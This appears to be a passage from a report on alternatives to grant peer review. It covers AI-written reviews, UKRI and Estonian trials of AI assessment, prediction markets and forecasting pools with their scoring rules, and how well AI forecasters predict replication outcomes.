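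A golden ticket's weakness is that it depends entirely on one reviewer's highest marks, and at the Novo Nordisk Foundation the experts' highest marks were their least trustworthy. A reviewer could also easily use a ticket to do a friend a favour. If the hypothetical funder gave each of its four reviewers one ticket, it would risk 8 percent of its grants, and it would learn over several years whether those grants did unusually well or badly. It should also treat a ticket as a sign of stronger conviction than a mark of 5, because a reviewer can give any number of 5s but has only one ticket.

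### Reviews written by AI

Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard run rapidPeer, a service that pays academics to review colleagues' draft papers. They compared human reviews with AI-written ones, expecting to find good reasons to keep using people. Inside Higher Ed reported that they took 134 human reviews of 124 papers from 2019 to 2026 and had Anthropic's Claude Opus write an equivalent review for each. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in every pair. Three former journal editors, shown ten random pairs, preferred it in 87 percent of the pairs they judged.

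One language model's judgement of another's prose is weak evidence, so the finding rests mostly on the editors. If each of the three editors judged all ten pairs, 87 percent means 26 of 30 choices, which is much weaker evidence than 30 independent choices because the editors judged the same pairs. Still, such a lopsided result would be surprising if human reviews were generally better. The human reviewers were also paid and well regarded, so their reviews were probably better than the average volunteer's.

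In a much larger test at AAAI-26, a major AI conference, the organisers gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones, for less than $1 per paper (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations. In 5,834 survey responses, authors and reviewers rated them above human reviews on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in finding technical errors. On the other three, respondents found the AI reviews more likely to dwell on minor issues, make technical errors and offer unhelpful suggestions.

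The survey was voluntary, and everyone knew which review came from AI. In written comments, the most common complaint about the AI reviews was weak judgement of novelty, significance and impact. The pattern in the survey answers matches the results of a test that doesn't depend on opinion. Biswas and colleagues planted errors in 783 copies of published papers, and the system caught 76 percent of errors in correctness and 75 percent of those in how the authors had evaluated their work, but only 45 percent of those concerning the paper's significance.

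### Why better reviews need not mean better choices

A review can be very useful to an author without helping a funder decide what to fund. Suppose proposal A asks an important question but has six faults that its author could fix in a week, while proposal B asks a dull question and has a flawless plan. A thorough reviewer would list all six of A's faults and find none in B. Both reviews would be excellent, but a funder that counted faults would choose B, even though A asks the more important question.

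King and Worthington's judges compared reviews of the same paper and weren't asked which of two papers deserved publication. We can't answer that question from AAAI-26 either, because every paper got an AI review, which left no comparison group. Only 13.8 percent of the reviewers and committee members who responded said the AI review had changed their view of the paper, and 55.6 percent said it had not.

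Language models' scores are less impressive than their written reviews. *PRAIB*, a preprint from May 2026 quoted in the newsletter Scalene, compared five models with human reviewers and found the models' ratings "less variable, positively biased, and overconfident".

Proposals also give an AI reviewer less to work with than papers do. Much of the AI reviewer's strength at AAAI-26 was in checking mathematics, evaluations and claims against results, and a proposal has no results yet. An AI reviewer can still check whether the cited work exists or a control group is missing, and its report could prevent some of the misreadings that divided the *TASTE* researchers. The report would need to be short, because people at AAAI-26 complained about the length of the AI reviews, and five extra minutes on each of 240 readings would use 20 of the hypothetical funder's 120 hours.

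Applicants may also use AI in distributed review without permission. Biswas and colleagues note that reviewers already use AI against explicit guidance, and applicants who must write eight reviews to keep their own proposal under consideration have a strong reason to do the same. If many of them use the same model, the problem of monoculture returns.

### What UKRI and Estonia plan to test

UKRI is trying several of these methods at once. The number of grants it awards has halved in seven years while applications have risen by more than 80 percent, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*. Those figures imply that the success rate fell to a little over a quarter of what it was. In September 2026, UKRI announced eight measures that would apply from October, partly to help halve processing times by 2031.

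Two of the measures should reduce the number of applications. UKRI will work with universities to limit demand, and it will concentrate money for government priorities on larger, longer grants. Two more change who reads the applications. UKRI will use distributed review more widely and test letting staff reject weak applications at the start. It will also interview applicants for some higher-risk awards, try weighting separate criteria, and let programme directors choose the assessment method that suits each call. Finally, it will explore AI-assisted assessment, starting with a trial that compares AI assessments of past applications with the decisions people made.

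That is a safe way to begin, since no applicant can lose a grant because of it. But it measures agreement with unreliable decisions. If the average of three reviewers' marks has a reliability of 0.4, even a perfect model of their shared opinion would correlate with it at only 0.63. With nine reviewers and a reliability of 0.7, the limit rises to 0.84. UKRI should therefore include applications from its distributed review trials, where each application has many independent marks. It also needs to make sure that the model's training data didn't reveal which projects won, because descriptions of funded research are usually public.

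Rejection of proposals by agency staff is getting a similar trial. The Research on Research Institute (2026) is running a shadow experiment, with UKRI as the leading participant, in which staff predict which proposals are least likely to succeed but nobody acts on the predictions. The "la Caixa" Foundation also didn't act on its models' predictions in their first year.

The Estonian Research Council is also testing AI on projects that experts have already evaluated. According to ERR News in *Prorector*, Mari Moora of the University of Tartu, who had earlier blamed AI for a rise in dull applications, sent the council her objections. She asked where the data would go, whether AI would treat unconventional ideas fairly, and whether researchers would start writing for the algorithm. Kristiina Tõnnisson, the council's director, replied that the models run in closed environments, that no team had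 objected to the use of its project, and that the test is meant to find out which criteria AI handles badly. The council hoped to draw its first conclusions before Christmas.

### Who answers for the decision?

Moora's most serious objection is about accountability. A human expert is personally responsible for an assessment, has to declare conflicts of interest and can lose her reputation. Moora argues that if an AI assessment influences a funding decision, it becomes harder to establish whether the decision was justified and lawful, and unclear how a rejected applicant could show that something went wrong.

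Human review gives applicants less recourse than this contrast suggests. UKRI's *How we make decisions* states that its funding decisions are final, and applicants who never learn a reviewer's name can hardly damage that reviewer's reputation. A frozen model has one advantage over a human reviewer who has already read the proposal, because an investigator can rerun the model with one detail changed and see whether the score moves.

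The objection is much stronger when no person has read the proposal. UKRI promises to keep human judgement central to its decisions, yet in the UKRI-funded cybersecurity call mentioned at the start, AI removed half the applications before anyone saw them. An applicant rejected this way has no reviewer's reasons to dispute, and any explanation the model writes may not describe what produced its score.

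A funder that shortlists with a proxy could make a named official responsible for each rejection, keep the model version and score on file, and offer a human reading on appeal. The hypothetical funder rejects 760 proposals unread. If one in ten of those applicants appealed, reading their proposals would take 38 hours, almost a third of its senior reviewers' time. The funder could instead have applicants from a different call read these proposals first, and send the senior reviewers only the appeals that those readers support.

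## Forecasts and prediction markets as substitutes for review

Panels, applicants and AI reviewers give opinions about proposals, and a funder can rarely check whether those opinions were right. A forecaster instead predicts something the funder should be able to check later, such as whether a project will reach a stated milestone. The funder can then pay forecasters for accuracy without knowing beforehand who the good judges are.

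### How a market combines opinions

In a *prediction market*, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount, say £1, if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the event has a 70 percent chance will buy at any price below 70 pence, which pushes the price up. Someone who thinks it has a 40 percent chance will sell. The price where trading settles is roughly the traders' joint estimate of the probability.

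Few people trade on scientific questions, so a trader may find nobody to trade with. Organisers therefore use an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy and sell. A common pricing formula is the logarithmic market scoring rule:

price of "yes" = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

Here y and n are the numbers of "yes" and "no" contracts the program has sold, and b sets how hard the price is to move. If b is 100 and nobody has traded, the price is 50 pence. A trader who buys 50 "yes" contracts pays about £28 and moves the price to 62 pence. She gains £22 if the event happens and loses £28 if it doesn't, so the trade is worthwhile only if she thinks the event has more than a 56 percent chance of happening. The organiser can lose up to £69 on each question, or £69,000 on 1,000 proposals, which is in effect what it pays for the information.

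A *forecasting pool* is simpler. Each person states a probability. The organiser averages the answers and later pays each person using a formula based on accuracy.

Forecasts and prediction markets can both predict a research result, a later evaluation or a named expert's verdict. These correspond only loosely to the three targets a proxy can have, and they differ in whether the outcome ever becomes known.

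| What people forecast | When the answer arrives | Is there an answer for a rejected proposal? |
|---|---|---|
| A research result | When the project ends, often years later | Almost never |
| A later evaluation of the work | When a panel meets, often later still | Almost never |
| A named expert's verdict on the proposal | When she reads it, within weeks | Yes, if she reads it |

### Betting on replications

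Most of the evidence comes from replications, which repeat a published experiment with new participants to see whether the result holds. In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) ran markets on whether 44 psychology findings would replicate, and gave each trader $100 to bet with. Other teams finished 41 of the replications in time, and 16 succeeded. Counting a final price above 50 percent as a prediction of success, the markets were right about 29 of the 41 (71 percent). The traders had also stated their own probabilities before trading, and a simple average of those was right only 58 percent of the time. Weighting the average by self-reported expertise lowered this to 50 percent.

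The advantage disappeared in a later project by Camerer and colleagues (2018), who replicated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. The market and the survey each predicted 18 of the 21 outcomes correctly. In *Predicting replicability*, Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021) pooled these two projects with two others.

| Findings replicated | Number | Market right | Survey of the same people right |
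|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, Dreber and colleagues | 40 | 70% | 58% |
| Experimental economics | 18 | 61% | 61% |
| Psychology, Many Labs 2 | 24 | 75% | 67% |
| Social science, Camerer and colleagues | 21 | 86% | 86% |
| All | 103 | 73% | 66% |

The overall difference of seven findings could easily be due to chance. Prices were also closer to the outcomes on average, with an error of 0.38 compared with 0.42 for the survey, and that difference is less likely to be due to chance. But most of this advantage comes from prices being more extreme than the survey averages. When Gordon and colleagues used the share of respondents who thought each finding would replicate, instead of averaging their probabilities, the survey's error fell to 0.39. The traders also had up to two weeks after answering the survey to read more and watch each other's bets, so trading itself may explain little of the advantage.

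Predictions based only on the original p-value would have been as accurate as either method. Among findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less, which means fairly strong statistical evidence, about 74 percent replicated, compared with 28 percent of the rest. These rates imply that someone who predicted success only for the first group would have been right about 73 percent of the time, the same as the market. Traders could see the p-values, and they may have known other useful things. But a proposal has no p-value, so forecasters of proposals would lack the most informative clue in these studies.

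Newer replications give similar results. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations with the outcomes of 0.43 for market prices and 0.26 for survey answers, but the margins of error are too wide to say which is better. The largest effort is SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. Its replications of 164 papers succeeded 49 percent of the time, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

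*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) compares forecasts from two SCORE teams with the results of 37 replications. The teams had forecast the replicability of 3,000 papers. Replication Markets used paid surveys and markets, and was right 73 percent of the time. repliCATS had groups discuss each claim in a structured way and then combined their private estimates, much as in the IDEA protocol, and was right 68 percent of the time. The difference amounts to about two papers out of 37, and the teams were equally good at ranking findings that replicated above those that didn't. The Replication Markets figure covers surveys and trading together, but it gives no reason to think that a market beats a well-run discussion.

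Compared with forecasting replications, forecasting new experiments is closer to forecasting proposals, and people seem much worse at it. In *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* (2021), Viganola, Buckles and colleagues asked researchers to forecast, in a survey and a prediction market, the results for 22 hypotheses that teams in a DARPA social science programme were about to test with new experimental designs. Neither the survey nor the market predicted the results well. With only 22 hypotheses this could be bad luck, but it is what we would expect if forecasters in the replication markets relied heavily on the original results.

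### Betting on evaluations

A market can also predict a panel's judgements. Every few years, the UK grades the research of its university departments in the Research Excellence Framework (REF), which is expensive and takes up a lot of academics' time. *Using prediction markets to forecast research evaluations* (Munafo, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2015) tested whether a market could produce similar information about 33 chemistry departments before the 2014 results came out. Sixteen researchers and PhD students each had £30 to bet on the range in which a department's average grade would fall.

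Six of the eight departments with the highest market forecasts finished in the top eight, and the forecast for Cambridge, 3.54 out of 4, was exactly right. But Liverpool, forecast to come about fifteenth with 2.85, came second with 3.50. Most forecasts were too low, probably because so few people traded. Every department's forecast started at 2.75, the typical department attracted only four traders, and two attracted none, so their forecasts stayed at 2.75. The market forecasts correlated at 0.92 with the answers the same 16 traders had already given in an unpaid survey, so the market added little information.

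Predicting grades for single papers is a harder test and more like judging proposals. *Can prediction markets be used to help assess research quality?* (Thomson, 2022) describes six markets at three British universities in which academics predicted the grades of 170 pieces of work from their own departments. The official grades of single papers are secret, so the researchers compared prices with the grades given by each department's practice panel. The correlation was 0.48. Under the earlier bell-curve assumptions, a market with that correlation would put about 66 percent of random pairs in the same order as the panel, which would make it a useful proxy for shortlisting.

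It would also be slow. The markets took about 50 minutes of staff time per paper. At that rate, 1,000 proposals would take 833 hours, compared with 500 hours for the senior reviewers to read them all. This may still be worthwhile, because less senior people would supply the hours. Thomson suggests using markets only for the middle of the range, after a machine-learning model has picked out the clearly strong and clearly weak papers. If the model and the market disagreed about a paper, it would go to a panel.

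### Forecasting one expert's verdict

A funder that trusts a particular reviewer can ask forecasters to predict her judgements. *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* (2019), a series on the forum LessWrong, describes a small trial in which forecasters predicted what the researcher Elizabeth Van Nostrand would conclude about claims from a history of the Industrial Revolution. She then investigated a random sample of the claims, and her conclusions settled the forecasts. Forecasters from the organisers' own network did better than people recruited online, which suggests that predicting an expert requires sharing some of her background.

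This design is attractive because forecasters predict the expert's opinion after research, but she has to research only a few of the questions. However, the trial was exploratory and had only one evaluator. Her questions were about historical facts, which forecasters can look up themselves, unlike a reviewer's opinion of whether a research question is dull.

The hypothetical funder could apply the same design to its 1,000 proposals. Each forecaster states a probability p that a senior reviewer would give a proposal at least 4 out of 5. The funder then draws 50 proposals at random, its reviewers read them without seeing the forecasts, and each forecaster receives for each of the 50

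payment = S × [1 − (v − p)²]

where v is 1 if the reviewer gave at least 4 and 0 if she didn't, and S is the maximum payment. This is a *quadratic scoring rule*. If a forecaster believes the true probability is q, her expected payment is

S × [1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)²]

Only the last term depends on the probability she reports, and it is smallest when p equals q. If she believes the probability is 30 percent, reporting 50 percent lowers her expected payment by 0.04S, and reporting 90 percent lowers it by 0.36S.

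The random draw doesn't change this. Each proposal has a 1 in 20 chance of counting whatever she says about it, so the draw divides her expected payment by 20 but her best answer stays the same. Dreber and colleagues suggested a similar device for replications that are too expensive to run in full. The draw must come after the forecasts, because otherwise nobody would put effort into the other 950.

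The scheme takes few readings away from the shortlist. Reading the 50 random proposals takes 25 of the reviewers' 120 hours, but about ten of those proposals would have been on the shortlist anyway, so the reviewers could still read the top 200 proposals by forecast, instead of 240. If the forecasts correlate at 0.6 with the reviewers' scores, the gain falls from 0.97 to 0.96, and at 0.3 it falls from 0.86 to 0.82. The 50 readings also serve as an audit of rejected proposals.

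The larger cost is in money. If ten minutes' reading lowers a forecaster's expected squared error by 0.05 and her time is worth £30 an hour, the reading costs her £5 and earns her 0.05 × S/20, so S must reach £2,000 to cover her time. The funder can avoid paying such sums for lazy forecasts by rewarding only the improvement over a fixed forecast, such as the average rate of high marks. A forecaster who read everything would then earn about £5,000 on average for 167 hours of work. But 50 noisy readings would decide the amount, so her actual pay would depend heavily on luck and could be negative.

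The funder could also settle the forecasts with considered verdicts instead of half-hour ones. Five verdicts of twelve hours each would take half of its reviewers' time, and each proposal would have only a 1 in 200 chance of receiving one, so the stakes would have to be another ten times larger. With either kind of verdict, forecasters are paid to predict what a reviewer will decide, so they will predict her prejudices as well as her insights.

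### When a rejected proposal never has a result

Forecasting a project's results would avoid those prejudices, but only funded projects produce results. Scoring the forecasts for funded proposals and cancelling the forecasts for the rest gives forecasters a reason to mislead.

A forecaster paid for accuracy can earn more by steering money to the worse project. Suppose she thinks proposal A has a 50 percent chance of reaching its milestone and proposal B has a 10 percent chance, and the funder will support only the one with the higher forecast. If she reports honestly, the funder chooses A, and her expected payment under the quadratic rule, with S at 1, is 0.75. If she reports 5 percent for A and 10 percent for B, the funder chooses B, and her expected payment rises to 0.91 because B's outcome is easier to predict.

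Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives*, show how to prevent this. The funder has to give every option some chance of selection, and divide the payment for each forecast by the chance that its option would be selected. A forecaster can still influence which project wins, but this no longer changes what she expects to earn, so honesty is again her best strategy. They also prove that the randomness is necessary, and that making the unwanted options less likely increases the funder's maximum possible payout.

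For the hypothetical funder, this might mean giving 45 grants to the proposals with the best forecasts and drawing the other five at random from the remaining 955. Payments on those five would be 191 times the normal rate. The random grants would lower the average value gained by about 9 percent, and if each grant were worth €1.5 million, the funder would spend €7.5 million on proposals it would otherwise have rejected. The random grants would also reduce the restriction of range in its data on outcomes, although the funder would still have to wait years for those outcomes.

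Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, ran such a market on 41 published experiments with 162 traders. They promised to replicate the 12 with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest and 2 drawn at random from the other 17, and they scaled up payments on those two to offset their lower chance of selection. Ten of the top 12 replicated, compared with four of the bottom 12. Prices correlated with the outcomes at 0.51, and the traders' survey answers did so at 0.48. The more complicated rules therefore did not seem to stop the market from working, but it again did little better than a survey. Replicating an online experiment also costs far less than funding a research project for five years.

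*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that can pay forecasters without knowing the outcome. Forecasters take turns, each seeing all the earlier forecasts. The market has some chance of ending after every turn. When it ends, the organiser pays everyone except the last few according to how close they came to the final forecast, which stands in for the truth because the final forecaster has seen the most information. If she is honest, an earlier forecaster's best guess of her forecast is his own honest estimate.

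The proof shows that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest, but not that people will be honest. If all the forecasters expect each other to give unusual proposals 10 percent, each does best by saying 10 percent, and their forecasts are never checked against an outside fact. The method resembles the bonuses for agreeing with the consensus that Aziz and colleagues criticised, although forecasters take turns, which gives later ones a reason to add what they know. A funder could reduce the danger by having a senior reviewer settle a few questions chosen at random.

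### A pilot on five proposals

The Federation of American Scientists' *Predicting Progress* describes a trial of forecasting on actual proposals. In autumn 2023 the Federation, a policy organisation, worked with the forecasting site Metaculus to collect 19 reviews of five life science proposals. Reviewers assumed that each project would receive $50 million over five years. They estimated the probability of reaching each of two milestones and predicted how a panel in 2032 would score each milestone's scientific and social impact.

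The impact scale ran from 1 to 10, and each extra point meant twice the impact. When the second milestone includes the first, the proposal's expected value is

u₁P₁ + (u₂ − u₁)P₂

where P is the probability of reaching a milestone and u is 2 raised to the power of its impact score (the pilot averaged the scientific and social values). Take an invented proposal with a 60 percent chance of an impact of 6 and a 30 percent chance of going on to an impact of 9. Its value is 64 × 0.6 + 448 × 0.3, or about 173. A safe proposal with a 90 percent chance of an impact of 7 is worth 128 × 0.9, or about 115. If the funder multiplied the raw scores by the probabilities instead, the safe proposal would win by 6.3 to 4.5. The doubling scale therefore helps risky projects, which is sensible if a few projects really do account for most of the value.

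It also magnifies disagreement. Academics surveyed by the Federation rated the scientific impact of an average NIH research grant at 5.2, give or take 1.5 points. A difference of 1.5 points changes the estimated value by a factor of almost three, so one enthusiastic reviewer could easily decide the result.

Most of the reviewers liked the approach, particularly the way it separated whether a project would work from whether it would matter. Some felt they were guessing, partly because the proposals were only a few pages long. One pointed out that applicants would have an incentive to write vague milestones that they could claim to have reached, and the Federation recommends that programme managers or reviewers help write the milestones. There was no control group. The Federation also had no grants to give, so the forecasts can be scored only if someone else funded one of the projects.

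### Would markets harm science?

Michael Thicke (2017), in *Prediction Markets for Science*, doubts that markets would fix problems such as biased peer review and asks whether they might make things worse. One reason for doubt is that an election draws thousands of traders who each know something different, while the dozen people who understand a specialised proposal have mostly read the same papers. In the pooled replication data, 90 percent of the improvement in accuracy came within the first 69 trades on a finding. A market therefore doesn't need a huge crowd, but at that rate 1,000 proposals would need 69,000 trades. A forecasting pool is more practical at that scale because each person gives only one number per proposal.

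A market price also comes without reasons, so a rejected applicant can't learn from it what was wrong with the proposal. The Federation of American Scientists asked its reviewers to explain their forecasts, and found the explanations essential for working out how the reviewers had understood the milestones. Asking for explanations answers much of the objection, but writing them takes up much of the time that forecasting would otherwise save.

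Money could also corrupt people's behaviour. A researcher who has bet against a project has a reason to withhold help from it, and an applicant could buy contracts in his own proposal to raise their price. Small stakes reduce these temptations, and Dreber and colleagues barred people from betting on replications they were helping to run. That rule would be harder to apply in a small field, where many qualified forecasters would also be applying for funding.

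The hardest objection to answer seems to be that markets need questions with clear answers, so a funder that relies on them will tend to favour research that provides such questions. Much of the conceptual work in AI safety has no result that could settle a bet. Forecasters can instead predict a trusted expert's verdict, but then their forecasts are only as good as the expert's judgement.

### AI forecasters

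Language models could make forecasting cheap enough to cover every proposal, but they still seem to do worse than people at predicting replications. SCORE's automated systems, which Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) describe in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, could not distinguish findings that replicated from findings that didn't. One of these systems was a prediction market populated by bots. Andrew Tyner, one of the programme's researchers, told The New York Times (2026) that AI's predictions were "still not that impressive", though he thought they might have some merit.

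A public competition has since produced better results. It scored teams by the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50 percent earns 0.25. According to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*, none of the ten teams beat 0.25 in the first round, all 15 did in the second, and 8 of 15 did in the third. In the second round, 78 percent of the findings that teams rated in their top fifth replicated, compared with 33 percent of those in their bottom fifth. In the third, the figures were 61 and 29 percent.

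These results slightly overstate the teams' performance, because they count only each team's best model, chosen after the outcomes were known. The third round covered just 41 findings, from health research instead of SCORE's mix of fields. Another measure is how often a forecaster gives a higher probability to a finding that replicated than to one that didn't. Guessing would score 50 percent. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports a median of 53 percent in the first round and 66 percent in the second. SCORE's human teams scored 76 percent, but on a different set of findings and by combining many people's forecasts, whereas the competition figure is for a typical entry.

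AI forecasters can also look better than they are when they are given people's forecasts. *ForecastBench*, a running test of AI forecasts, includes questions from prediction markets. *The Copier Line*, a forum post that analyses 527 ForecastBench entries, finds that 442 did significantly worse than the market price and none did significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. One model's forecasts followed the prices it was given almost exactly, which it could not do for a new proposal because there would be no market price.

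The hypothetical funder could still let models compete with people in its scheme, since the quadratic rule pays for accuracy from either. Training a reward model to minimise its squared error on senior reviewers' verdicts rewards accuracy in the same way. But a human forecaster can call a colleague to ask whether a laboratory really has the instrument it needs, while a model trained on 50 readings can use only the proposal's text and its earlier training.
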